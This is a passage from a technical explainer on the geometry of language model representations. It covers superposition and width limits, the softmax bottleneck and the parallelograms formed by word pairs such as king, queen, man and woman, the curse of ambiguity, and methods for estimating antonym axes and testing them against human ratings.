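If the contrasts have different strengths xⱼ, the typical interference is √(Σxⱼ²/d), so a single contrast with a strength of 10 causes as much interference as a hundred contrasts with a strength of 1. Correlations between directions can also shift a reading. If the direction for winter has a cosine of 0.3 with the cold end of the temperature axis, the temperature reading is 0.7 for hot soup in winter and −1.3 for cold soup in winter.

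Signed axes halve the necessary width when directions must be orthogonal, but reduce it only slightly when directions may overlap. With random directions, k = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee for every combination requires about 24,700 dimensions for half a million signed axes and 25,800 for a million separate poles. The difference is only about 4% because the required width depends on the logarithm of the number of directions, and usually only one pole of each contrast is active. Separate poles may well be worth the few extra dimensions if opposites occur together, as in "bittersweet".

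### Computing needs more width than storing

A model also has to combine features, for example to infer "may burn the tongue" from "is hot" and "is soup". *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the width needed to store N such results with the width needed to compute them. If only a small, fixed number are active at once, a width of order log N is enough to store them. A network that can learn any list of N such pairwise combinations needs a width of at least order √(N log N), assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

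The lower limit comes from counting. Different tasks require different weights, so there must be at least as many possible settings of the weights as there are tasks. The simplest case is a permutation, in which the network has to move each feature's value to the direction of another feature, following an arbitrary list. A million features have about 2 to the power 18.5 million permutations, so the weights must contain at least 18.5 million bits. One d-by-d layer with 8 bits per weight therefore needs d ≥ 1,520. For a billion features, the minimum d is about 59,600.

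The number of dimensions needed to store features grows much more slowly than the number of features. If two features are active and ε = 0.5, random directions can store a million features in about 880 dimensions and a billion in about 1,330.

Spreading the weights over 100 layers would reduce the minimum width for the permutations by a factor of ten. The limit also applies only to networks that can learn any task in the family. Shi and colleagues emphasise that a particular function may need much less width. They mention a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all pairwise combinations of n stored features readable at a width that grows roughly as √n. The limit therefore gives reason to expect that computation needs more width than storage, but it is a poor estimate of the width a language model needs.

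Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches their limit. In the simplest case, each output gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs send a signal of 1 to that set. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap slightly, which adds noise, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes it. The construction assumes at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log n, which makes the network impractically wide for k = 10.

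Li and colleagues study a less demanding task, in which every combination has its own output neuron and only the stored vector has to be compact. If n = k⁴ and k is large, reading individual features requires a width of about 18k ln k, while detecting every active pair directly requires about 50k ln k. With 32 active features out of about a million, these widths are roughly 2,000 and 5,500 dimensions. Detecting a pair is harder because the errors of two readings add up, while the difference between one active feature and two is still only 1. A network could avoid the extra width by identifying features in one layer and combining them in the next.

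There is some evidence that training can find computations in which features share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with two active on average. Trained to minimise the squared error, the network computed half of the outputs perfectly and ignored the others. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative they tested in which features didn't share neurons.

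In this network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. The outputs were systematically too small, which limited false signals for inactive features. Language models are trained on a different loss, so it is unclear how far they share neurons in the same way.

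## Which words the output layer can predict together

A language model's output layer, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into one score for every token. Llama 2 7B computes 32,000 scores from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Some sets of next words may therefore be impossible to predict together, however good the earlier layers are.

If hot and cold lie at opposite ends of a single axis, with lukewarm between them, the output layer can't make hot and cold both likely and lukewarm unlikely. Suppose d = 1 and the only output vectors are 1 for hot, 0 for lukewarm and −1 for cold. A state h then gives scores of h, 0 and −h. After the text "One tap runs hot and the other runs cold. She opened one of them, and the water was", hot and cold should be about equally likely, and lukewarm unlikely. But hot and cold have equal scores only at h =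 0, where lukewarm has the same score, so each word gets a third of the probability. Adding a second dimension makes the right prediction possible. With output vectors (1, 1) for hot, (0, 0) for lukewarm and (−1, 1) for cold, the state (0, 5) gives hot and cold 49.8% each and lukewarm 0.3%.

### The softmax bottleneck

Imagine a table of scores with one row per context and one column per token. Every entry is the dot product of a state and an output vector, both with d numbers, so the table's rank is at most d. To get log-probabilities, softmax subtracts the same number from every score in a row:

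log p(i) = score i − log Σ exp(score j)

The subtracted numbers form a table with identical columns, so its rank is 1. The table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1.

The same limit can take the form of equations. Any d + 2 output vectors have a weighted sum c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … that equals zero, with weights that add up to zero but aren't all zero. Because the weights add up to zero, the subtracted number cancels out, so

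c₁ log p(1) + c₂ log p(2) + … = 0

in every context. In the one-dimensional example, log p(hot) + log p(cold) always equals 2 log p(lukewarm). For Llama 2 7B, at least 27,903 independent equations of this kind hold in every context.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, presented the rank argument and named the limit. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. They suspected that the true rank is very high, possibly as high as the size of the vocabulary, because language is full of subtle dependencies on context. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. Models at the time had widths of a few hundred and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words.

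A high rank doesn't indicate how large the errors are or which words they affect. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion is as large as the difference between certainty and one in a thousand. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) similarly notes that squared error on log-probabilities emphasizes the tail of unlikely words. A model could differ from the true table in thousands of ways that hardly affect the text it produces. It is more useful to ask which sets of likely words the output layer can't predict together.

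### King, queen, man and woman

Gender and royalty have four combinations, and English has a word for each. With two signed axes, the output vectors could be king (1, 1), queen (−1, 1), man (1, −1) and woman (−1, −1). King + woman is then (0, 0), and so is queen + man. Scores are dot products, so they obey the same equation for every state:

score(king) + score(woman) = score(queen) + score(man)

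King and woman therefore can't both score higher than queen and man. For example, the state (2, 2) gives king a score of 4, queen and man 0, and woman −4. If king and woman should each have a 50% chance of coming next, the best state training can reach is (0, 0), which gives all four words 25%. The four words form a square, and only the pairs on its diagonals can't be predicted together. King and queen share a side, and the state (0, 3) gives each of them almost 50%.

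The word vectors need a component outside the plane that distinguishes one diagonal from the other. A component that all four words share doesn't help, because it changes all four scores by the same amount. If the third number is 0.1 for king and woman and −0.1 for queen and man, the state (0, 0, 30) gives the first pair scores of 3 and the second pair scores of −3, so king and woman each get a probability of 49.9%. If the third numbers were 1 and −1, a state of length 3 would give the same probabilities. A smaller extra component requires a longer state, but models usually normalise the final state, which limits its length.

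The example comes from Chang and McCallum's *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (2022). They explain that training tends to produce such parallelograms because a context that favours queen over king usually also favours woman over man, to a similar degree. In practice the equation holds only approximately. They consider a case in which king + woman differs from queen + man by a vector of length 0.01 and the state has a length of at most 20. The two sums of scores can then differ by at most 0.2. If king and woman are equally likely, together they can receive at most 52.5% of the four words' combined probability.

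They also proved more generally that whenever a few output vectors are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin, some subset of those words can't have positive scores above all the others. This condition doesn't involve the model's width, so four output vectors in the same plane cause the same problem in 4,096 dimensions as in two.

Chang and McCallum tested this on GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. They inserted two words from an analogy into sentence templates, such as one about a traveller who has visited Paris and Germany and prefers one of them. The embeddings of Paris and Germany lie on a diagonal of a parallelogram, because Paris + Germany is roughly France + Berlin. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 gave Paris a probability of 89%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. A version with several final states gave Paris 54% and Germany 39%.

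The table shows perplexity on word pairs that did not appear in fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The mixture averages the predictions of three final states.

| Word pairs | Diagonal, one state | Diagonal, mixture | Side, one state | Side, mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common capitals and countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| World capitals and countries | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
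| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family words | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For place names, the mixture helped much more on the diagonals than on the sides, as the geometry predicts. For family words, which include king and queen, the mixture made little difference on either. Chang and McCallum also froze the output vectors during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning couldn't move the four words out of their plane. The experiment is good evidence that parallelograms cause errors in GPT-2, but it doesn't show how often current models make these errors.

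### Sets of equally likely words

How wide must a model be to avoid such failures altogether? In August 2026, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, answered this for sets of s equally likely words, where s is the support size (they write k). They showed that an output layer can represent every such set if and only if

d ≥ 2s

provided the vocabulary has at least 2s + 2 words and at least d + 1.

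To represent a set of words, a state must give them the same score and every other word a lower one. Multiplying the state by an ever larger factor then drives the probability of all other words towards 0. The proof of the lower limit on dimensions uses Radon's theorem: any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups such that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. The same weighted averages of the scores must then be equal too, so the words in one group can't all score higher than the words in the other. With d = 2, the two groups can be king and woman, and queen and man. With d = 3 and five words, the line between some two words typically passes through the triangle formed by the other three, and those two can't be the top pair. In general, the smaller group has at most (d + 2)/2 words, so 2s − 1 dimensions are too few to represent every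 set of s words.

2s dimensions are enough because the polynomial that ranks any set of documents first in a search engine gives every document in the set the same score.

The smallest open model in Guha's table, with d = 640, could therefore represent any 320 words as equally likely, and Llama 2 7B could represent any 2,048 that way. Zucchet and colleagues measure the ambiguity of real predictions by the effective support size, the exponential of the entropy. This size equals s when s words are equally likely. The soup example, with hot at 87.6%, cold at 11.8% and Tuesday at 0.6%, has an effective support size of only 1.5.

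The theorem assumes that the earlier layers can produce any state with perfect precision and that the gaps between scores can be arbitrarily small. A second theorem allows small errors in each state. With random output vectors, a width of order s log(V/s) is enough, where V is the size of the vocabulary. The gaps between scores shrink as 1/√s, and the tolerable error in the state shrinks slightly more slowly. For 100 words out of 32,000, s ln(V/s) is about 580, compared with a width of 200 under the first theorem's assumptions, but the second theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies this figure.

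The bound of 2s also assumes the best possible output vectors, which training doesn't aim to produce. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, enough for any 384 equally likely words, but it had trouble with two. The output layer can fail to predict a few words together if they share two signed axes, even when hundreds of dimensions are available. There is probably a trade-off, because shared axes let a model apply what it has learned about king and queen to prince and princess but also create parallelograms. For typical widths, the arrangement of small groups of related words therefore matters more than d.

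### Tests of the curse of ambiguity

Zucchet and colleagues give several reasons why ambiguous contexts are hard, and width is one of them. An output layer can also store fewer contexts when they are ambiguous. A layer they trained with d = 128 and 128 output words learned the correct set of next words for about 1,030 random contexts at s = 4, but for fewer than 400 at s = 16. Ambiguous contexts also take longer to learn, and training on one sampled next word at a time adds noise that is absent when only one word is possible.

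To separate these causes, they generated text with known probabilities, using counts of which words follow each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They then trained a four-layer transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model made larger errors on the more ambiguous ones, mostly because it gave some probability to words that never follow them.

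More training and more parameters reduced errors at all levels of ambiguity. A larger embedding dimension considerably reduced errors in ambiguous contexts but hardly changed them in contexts with a single possible next word, as one would expect from the theorem. Training on the full probabilities instead of sampled words had a similar effect. These results are the best experimental evidence that embedding dimension matters specifically for ambiguity, although they come from a very small model.

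Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in and compared OLMo-2 1B with it. They estimated how common a context is by counting similar states in 100,000 text sequences. Again, the two models' predictions differed more in ambiguous contexts. This comparison can't isolate the effect of width, because the models differ in other ways and the larger one also makes errors. The trend was less clear than in the artificial text. The predictions were very similar in some rare contexts, where the next word could be copied from earlier in the text.

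Another way to test the bottleneck is to compare a model's predictions with its training data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, July 2026) does this for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. For about 84,000 contexts, it compares the models' predictions with how often each token came next in the training text. The two matched almost perfectly in a fifth of the contexts, differing by at most 0.56% of the probability, but the difference was large in many others.

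Izzo then tested how much of the difference the bottleneck could explain. He fitted a state for every context and an output vector for every token, constrained only by their width of 2,560 numbers, the same as in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. This fit came far closer to the frequencies than even the largest trained models did, so the width of the output layer can't be the main reason for the trained models' deviations on these contexts.

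As Izzo points out, the fit covers 84,000 contexts, whereas training involves about 300 billion predictions, and the low rank might not persist with more contexts. The result isn't surprising, because by the 2s theorem 2,560 dimensions are enough for any 1,280 equally likely words. Frequencies in the training data are also an imperfect target, since a context that occurs once has a single next word, and a model that matched it exactly would have memorised the text. However, Izzo found that models do poorly on frequent contexts with many possible continuations, which agrees with the results of Zucchet and colleagues.

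### Ranking a single word first

Often only the most likely word matters, as in greedy decoding, which always outputs the word with the highest score. In the one-dimensional example at the start of this section, lukewarm can tie for the highest score but never have it alone, because its score is always the average of the scores for hot and cold. The same is true in any number of dimensions for a word whose output vector lies inside the region spanned by the other vectors (their convex hull). Its score is a weighted average of other words' scores, so at least one of those scores is as high.

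Demeter and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and found signs of it in small language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez then developed an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). For each token, they searched for a state that ranks it first, and if the search failed, they used linear programming to determine whether such a state exists. They found unreachable tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models they tested and in none of the seven language models. These tokens were mostly rare or noisy, so Grivas and colleagues expect little effect on quality.

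High-dimensional output layers are unlikely to have words that can never rank first. A state of length 1 that points in the same direction as a word's output vector gives that word a score equal to the vector's length, while nearly orthogonal vectors get scores close to 0. Among 30,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, no cosine is likely to exceed 0.2, so a word can rank first if its vector is at least a fifth as long as the longest other vector. A bias, which is a constant added to each word's score, can also allow a word to rank first when its vector lies between those of other words. A bias of 1 for lukewarm makes it the top word whenever h is between −1 and 1.

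In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) go further and prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely word in every context almost exactly the right probability. If all the output vectors lie on a circle, a state that points towards a word ranks it first, and making the state longer raises the word's probability from 1/V towards 1. In theory, then, width hardly constrains greedy prediction. With 32,000 words on the circle, however, the state would need a length of about 52 million for the top word's score to exceed its neighbours' by 1. Godey and Artzi also cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends the argument to the probabilities of several of the most likely words.

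### How the output layer compresses training signals

Even if suitable output vectors and states exist, training has to find them, which is the subject of Godey and Artzi's March 2026 paper. The error for each word is its predicted probability minus the correct one. Backpropagation, the method that passes corrections back to earlier layers, multiplies each error by the word's output vector and adds up the results. So V errors become a correction of only d numbers, and some of the information can cancel out.

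In the parallelogram, it all cancels out. Suppose king and woman should each have 50%, and the model gives all four words 25%. The errors are −0.25 for king and woman and 0.25 for queen and man, so the correction for the state is

−0.25 (1, 1) − 0.25 (−1, −1) + 0.25 (−1, 1) + 0.25 (1, −1) = (0, 0)

The prediction is wrong, but the earlier layers receive no signal to change.

Godey and Artzi make the general argument in terms of rank. A small training step can change the table of scores by a table of rank at most 2d, with d from changing the states and d from changing the output vectors. The ideal change usually has a rank close to V, so the actual step can't match it. They measured how much gets lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The part of the errors that cancels out had 95% to 99% of the total length, and the part that reached the earlier layers had a cosine of roughly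 0.1 to 0.3 with the original errors.

The loss is less severe than these figures make it seem. The lost and surviving parts combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so if the lost part has 95% of the total length, the surviving part still has 31%. A random output table with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096 and V = 128,256) would lose about 98% by the same measure, so trained models do about as well as a random one. A better output table could preserve more, since Godey and Artzi found that relatively few dimensions contain 50% to 70% of the signal.

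The lost part of the errors seems to matter. Shifting the scores in the direction of the full errors reduced the loss far more than shifting them by the same amount in the direction of the surviving part. The surviving part worked better in wider models, and two Pythia models with the same width but different sizes gave almost the same results. This comparison sets a very high standard, though, because a direct shift can correct each context separately, while a network's parameters affect many contexts at once.

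To measure how this compression affects training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had internal states of width 4,096, which the output layer first compressed to between 32 and 4,096 numbers. The model without compression needed only 700 million tokens, about one sixteenth of the training, to reach the final loss of the model with 32 numbers. Even the step from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. However, compression also limits which probabilities the output layer can represent. With 32 numbers, it can make every word in any chosen set equally likely only for sets of up to s = 16 words, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from lost training signals.

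They tried to separate the two effects with an artificial language in which every text repeats one symbol over and over. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language and the model had 576, so representation can't explain why training became harder as the number of symbols grew from 1,024 to 131,072. With the largest vocabulary, no learning rate they tried worked properly. But the amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and 300 times in the largest. Some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples.

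### Other output layers

One remedy is to increase d, but an output layer needs V − 1 dimensions to represent every possible distribution over V words. For 32,000 tokens, the output table alone would then have about a billion entries, compared with 131 million at d = 4,096. Using more than one final state is another remedy, and it adds far fewer parameters.

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which calculates several states from the last one, turns each into probabilities with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of those probabilities. In the parallelogram, the state (3, 3) gives king 99.5% and the state (−3, −3) gives woman 99.5%. Averaging the two sets of probabilities with equal weights gives each of these words 49.8%. The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the states first gives (0, 0), which assigns 25% to each of the four words.

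The mixture reduced the perplexity of a 2017 model on a standard collection of news text from 57.3 to 54.4, while using slightly fewer parameters. It is less clear that the higher rank caused this improvement. Chang and McCallum cite the 2021 paper *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* as evidence that higher rank is not enough to explain why mixtures help.

Another proposal, from the 2019 work on monotonic functions, passes every score through a learned increasing function before the softmax. This can raise the rank of the table without extra states. But an increasing function doesn't change the order of the scores, so king and woman still can't both rank above queen and man.

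The main cost of a mixture is that the model has to score the whole vocabulary several times. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, avoid this by using a separate state only for words that have already appeared in the text. In a sentence that mentions a king and a woman, these two words get their scores from one state, while queen and man get theirs from another, so the equation no longer connects them. Chang and colleagues compared several output layers on GPT-2 Small:

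| Output layer | Time per batch | Perplexity on web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state | 82.9 ms | 18.96 |
| One state, extra inputs | 85.6 ms | 18.74 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 130.2 ms | 18.97 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, extra inputs | 133.2 ms | 18.68 |
| Separate state for words in the text, extra inputs | 94.8 ms | 18.48 |
| All of their cheaper methods combined | 119.9 ms | 18.43 |

The extra inputs are states from earlier layers and positions, which the output layer uses along with the final state. They account for almost half of the gain from the separate state. The mixture on its own took 57% longer and didn't reduce perplexity.

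None of these methods was designed to preserve more of the training signal. Godey and Artzi tried three quick fixes to preserve more of it, such as pushing the output vectors towards orthogonality, but all of them slowed training down. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) reports a more successful approach, which adds a second output layer that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. About 60% of the tokens in a popular training collection occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context, so a model has many opportunities to copy.

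The copying layer compares states with each other instead of with a fixed table of output vectors, which gives training signals another route to the earlier layers. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the layer added 0.5% to the parameter count and about 3% to the computation. The model reached a standard model's final loss 1.25 times faster, or twice as fast if its layers could only look back 256 tokens. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

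Copying helps directly when both candidates are already in the text, as in "the king or the woman", but it can't supply "hot" or "cold" after "The soup is too". But predictions of words the model didn't copy also improved, which suggests that the extra training signal benefits the earlier layers in general.

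## Finding and testing an opposite axis in a trained model

A trained model has no labels on its directions. To find out whether it stores hot and cold on one signed axis, researchers estimate the axis from words and then test it. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect pairs of words that differ along the contrast, such as hot and cold, boiling and freezing, and warm and cool.
2. Choose which vectors to use: the embeddings, the output vectors, or the internal states at some layer.
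3. Decide whether to centre the vectors, by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, and whether to rescale them.
4. In each pair, subtract one word's vector from the other's. Scale the differences to length 1 and average them.
5. Project other words onto this average, using dot products or cosines.
6. Compare the results with human ratings of the same words.
7. Move a word's vector along the axis and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

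Subtraction removes whatever the two words share, so the method works even though opposites have similar vectors. But a single difference also contains any other differences between the two words. King and queen differ in gender and are also different playing cards, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out.

Averaging reduces this problem. Suppose each difference has a cosine of 0.4 with the true axis, and the remaining parts have nothing in common. The average of N differences then has a cosine with the true axis of

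0.4 / √(0.16 + 0.84/N)

This is 0.60 for three pairs, 0.81 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred.

Embeddings are the simplest vectors to use because each token has only one. However, they can't reflect context, and every word has to be a single token. Output vectors show how a contrast affects the next word. Internal states can represent longer words and whole phrases, but the result depends on the layer and the prompt.

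Another option is to train a probe on labelled texts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) warn in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a probe also learns accidental correlations. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for French would partly detect men. Averaging the differences between English words and their French translations avoids this.

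### Antonym axes and human ratings

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied the procedure to the embedding tables of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion. They built each of 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten antonym pairs and calculated its cosine with each of 301 words. They then compared these cosines with a survey of 1,750 people in the US, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale.

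The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in the Gemma models and were somewhat weaker in the others. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the axis accounts for, which ranges from 9% to about half in the Gemma models. Part of the remaining variation is probably noise in the ratings.

The axes also overlapped with one another. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in more than 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.03 or less. The cosine between two axes correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed.

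Kozlowski and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions on the 28 scales, compared with the 11% expected if the scales were unrelated and varied equally. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found three components in human ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In the Gemma models, the first component was evaluation and the third was roughly activity. The second ran from blank and bland to colorful and savory, which doesn't match potency.

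To test whether these overlaps affect behaviour, they asked the models questions such as whether "winter" is more kind or more cruel. Before the model answered, they moved the embedding of "winter" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by 35% of its length, then restored its original length. This also shifted the answers about kindness, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest Gemma model, the shift averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes. Simple geometry predicts such side effects, because if two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word by 35% of its length along one changes its cosine with the other by about 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.1.

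Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with internal states, using 360 words and 32 scales. They averaged each word's states over four prompts, such as one asking for a definition, at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to over 0.8.

This time they steered the states of the rated word wherever it appeared in the prompt, but not the position that produces the answer, so the change could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word. The side effects on other scales again followed the cosines. Both the side effects and the effects on the intended scale were much smaller in the 70B model, so the larger model's scales aren't necessarily more independent.

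### Overlap that comes from meaning

These overlaps probably arise because the contrasts are correlated in meaning. People tend to describe kind things as good and soft, and the models learned from what people wrote. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the overlaps by itself. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 dimensions, enough to make 32 axes orthogonal and leave 3,040 for everything else. Interference from thousands of other features could force some overlap, but there would be no reason for it to match human ratings.

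Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued in 1986 that such overlap can be useful because it lets a network generalise from one feature to related ones, which orthogonal representations would prevent.

The choice of word pairs could also produce some of the overlap. Kind, beautiful and wise are all words of praise, so the axis built from each list of antonyms may include some of the good–bad contrast, even if the model also has a purer axis for kindness. The steering results don't rule this out, because moving a word along a mixed axis changes its position on both contrasts.

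A model needs more than three dimensions to represent 28 contrasts. Three components leave about half of the variation unexplained, and that half may be what distinguishes "beautiful" from "kind". Three dimensions also allow too few combinations of poles. In three dimensions, the boundary between the poles of each contrast is a plane through the origin. The 28 planes divide the space into at most 758 regions, so at most 758 of the 268 million possible combinations can be represented.

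In the 2026 study, three components contained over 45% of the variation among the axes themselves in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. If the axes were orthogonal and equal in length, three components would contain 9%. The 70B model is wider, with d = 8,192, and the extra width may allow related contrasts to separate more. But the two models also differ in depth and training, so the comparison is only weak evidence for an effect of width.

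### Angles depend on the units

A more basic problem with measuring the angle between two contrasts is that training doesn't fix the angles between output vectors. The output layer's predictions depend only on its scores, which are dot products of states and output vectors. Multiplying the first number of every output vector by 3 and dividing the first number of every state by 3 leaves all the scores unchanged. But it turns the orthogonal output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

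Park and colleagues therefore use meaning to choose the units. They call two contrasts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, English–French and male–female are separable because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations. They require separable contrasts to be orthogonal.

To apply the rule, Park and colleagues assume that separable contrasts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They then whiten the output vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If the vectors varied three times as much along the first number as along the second, whitening would shrink the first number by a factor of three and make (3, 1) and (3, −1) orthogonal again. The resulting measure of angle is called the causal inner product. Other measures satisfy the same rule, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring the one that whitening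 gives.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 contrasts in Llama 2 7B, including male–female, lower–upper case and several pairs of languages. For each word pair, it estimated the axis from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair's difference aligned with that axis better than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. The omitted pairs aligned better for every contrast except thing–part. Most axes were nearly orthogonal to one another, but related contrasts, such as those between verb forms, overlapped more.

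Steering worked as expected too. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". As the researchers added more of the male–female direction to the state, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. In a related test, the same direction raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the odds of capitalized "King" relative to "king".

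Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening reduced the average correlation between their axes and human ratings by about 20%. They argue that whitening removes overlaps that reflect real associations. Whitening is still useful for changing one contrast without disturbing others, but the original vectors are better for predicting which words people consider kind.

The linear representation hypothesis can thus be true under one choice of units and false under another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point by describing it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Rescaling never changes whether a set of directions is linearly independent or how many dimensions they span. If states and output vectors change together, as above, it also preserves how much a given step in the state raises one word's score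 over another's. But rescaling can change coherence, so a count of "nearly orthogonal" contrasts in a trained model means little unless the report states the scaling.

### Hierarchies and nonsense

Many properties, such as referring to an animal, have no natural opposite, since "not an animal" is hardly the other end of a scale. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) represents such a property by a vector whose dot product is the same with every word's vector if the word has the property, and 0 if it doesn't.

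Their theory predicts that a category's vector is its parent's vector plus an orthogonal part. For example, the vectors could be (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird. Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0) and bird minus mammal is (0, −1, 1), and both are orthogonal to animal. The theory predicts this because making the next word more likely to name an animal shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird.

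As with solid, liquid and gas, the contrasts between mammal, bird and fish span only two dimensions.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using the output vectors of Gemma 2B (d = 2,048). They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then scored the remaining words and random words on a scale where 1 means a word belongs to the category and 0 means it doesn't. The remaining words averaged close to 1 and the random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the remaining words also scored close to 0.

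Adding the plant–animal direction to the state raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average. But the reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for an individual pair typically changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The test also included words used to find the direction.

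*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* challenged an early version of this work with two new sets of words. The first grouped words by emotion, including joy and sadness. Joy words had values around 0 on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. The second grouped words at random, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in one group. These random groups passed the same orthogonality tests and formed the predicted simplex, with one corner per group. The longer version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry even with random, untrained output vectors.

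A meaningless category can pass the orthogonality test. Suppose soup, trumpet and Tuesday have the orthogonal vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), represents a category containing all three. Soup minus this average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the average is 0, so soup passes as a subcategory. Whitening makes all word vectors exactly orthogonal if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models have fewer dimensions, but most word vectors in high dimensions are still nearly orthogonal.

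Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness didn't use an estimated joy vector. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors, so they weren't orthogonal. They weren't opposite either, which makes sense if they share a component for "is an emotion". Finding the signed axis requires subtracting one vector from the other.

Park also agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and his team added several. One replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector were far from 0. Another shuffled the output vectors. The shuffled categories passed the test at first because the parent's words included the child's, as with soup and Tuesday. When the team estimated each category from a random 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category,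 the shuffled categories failed with negative cosines, while the cosines for the real categories stayed close to 0.

This only partly answers the critique. If parent and child vectors are unrelated, child minus parent points partly away from the parent, with a cosine of −0.71 for vectors of equal length. A cosine near 0 is therefore evidence that the child's vector contains the parent's. But the difference between two sibling vectors, such as mammal and bird, would be nearly orthogonal to the animal vector even if all three were random, so the critics are right that this orthogonality proves little. They are also right about the simplex, because almost any three points form a triangle.

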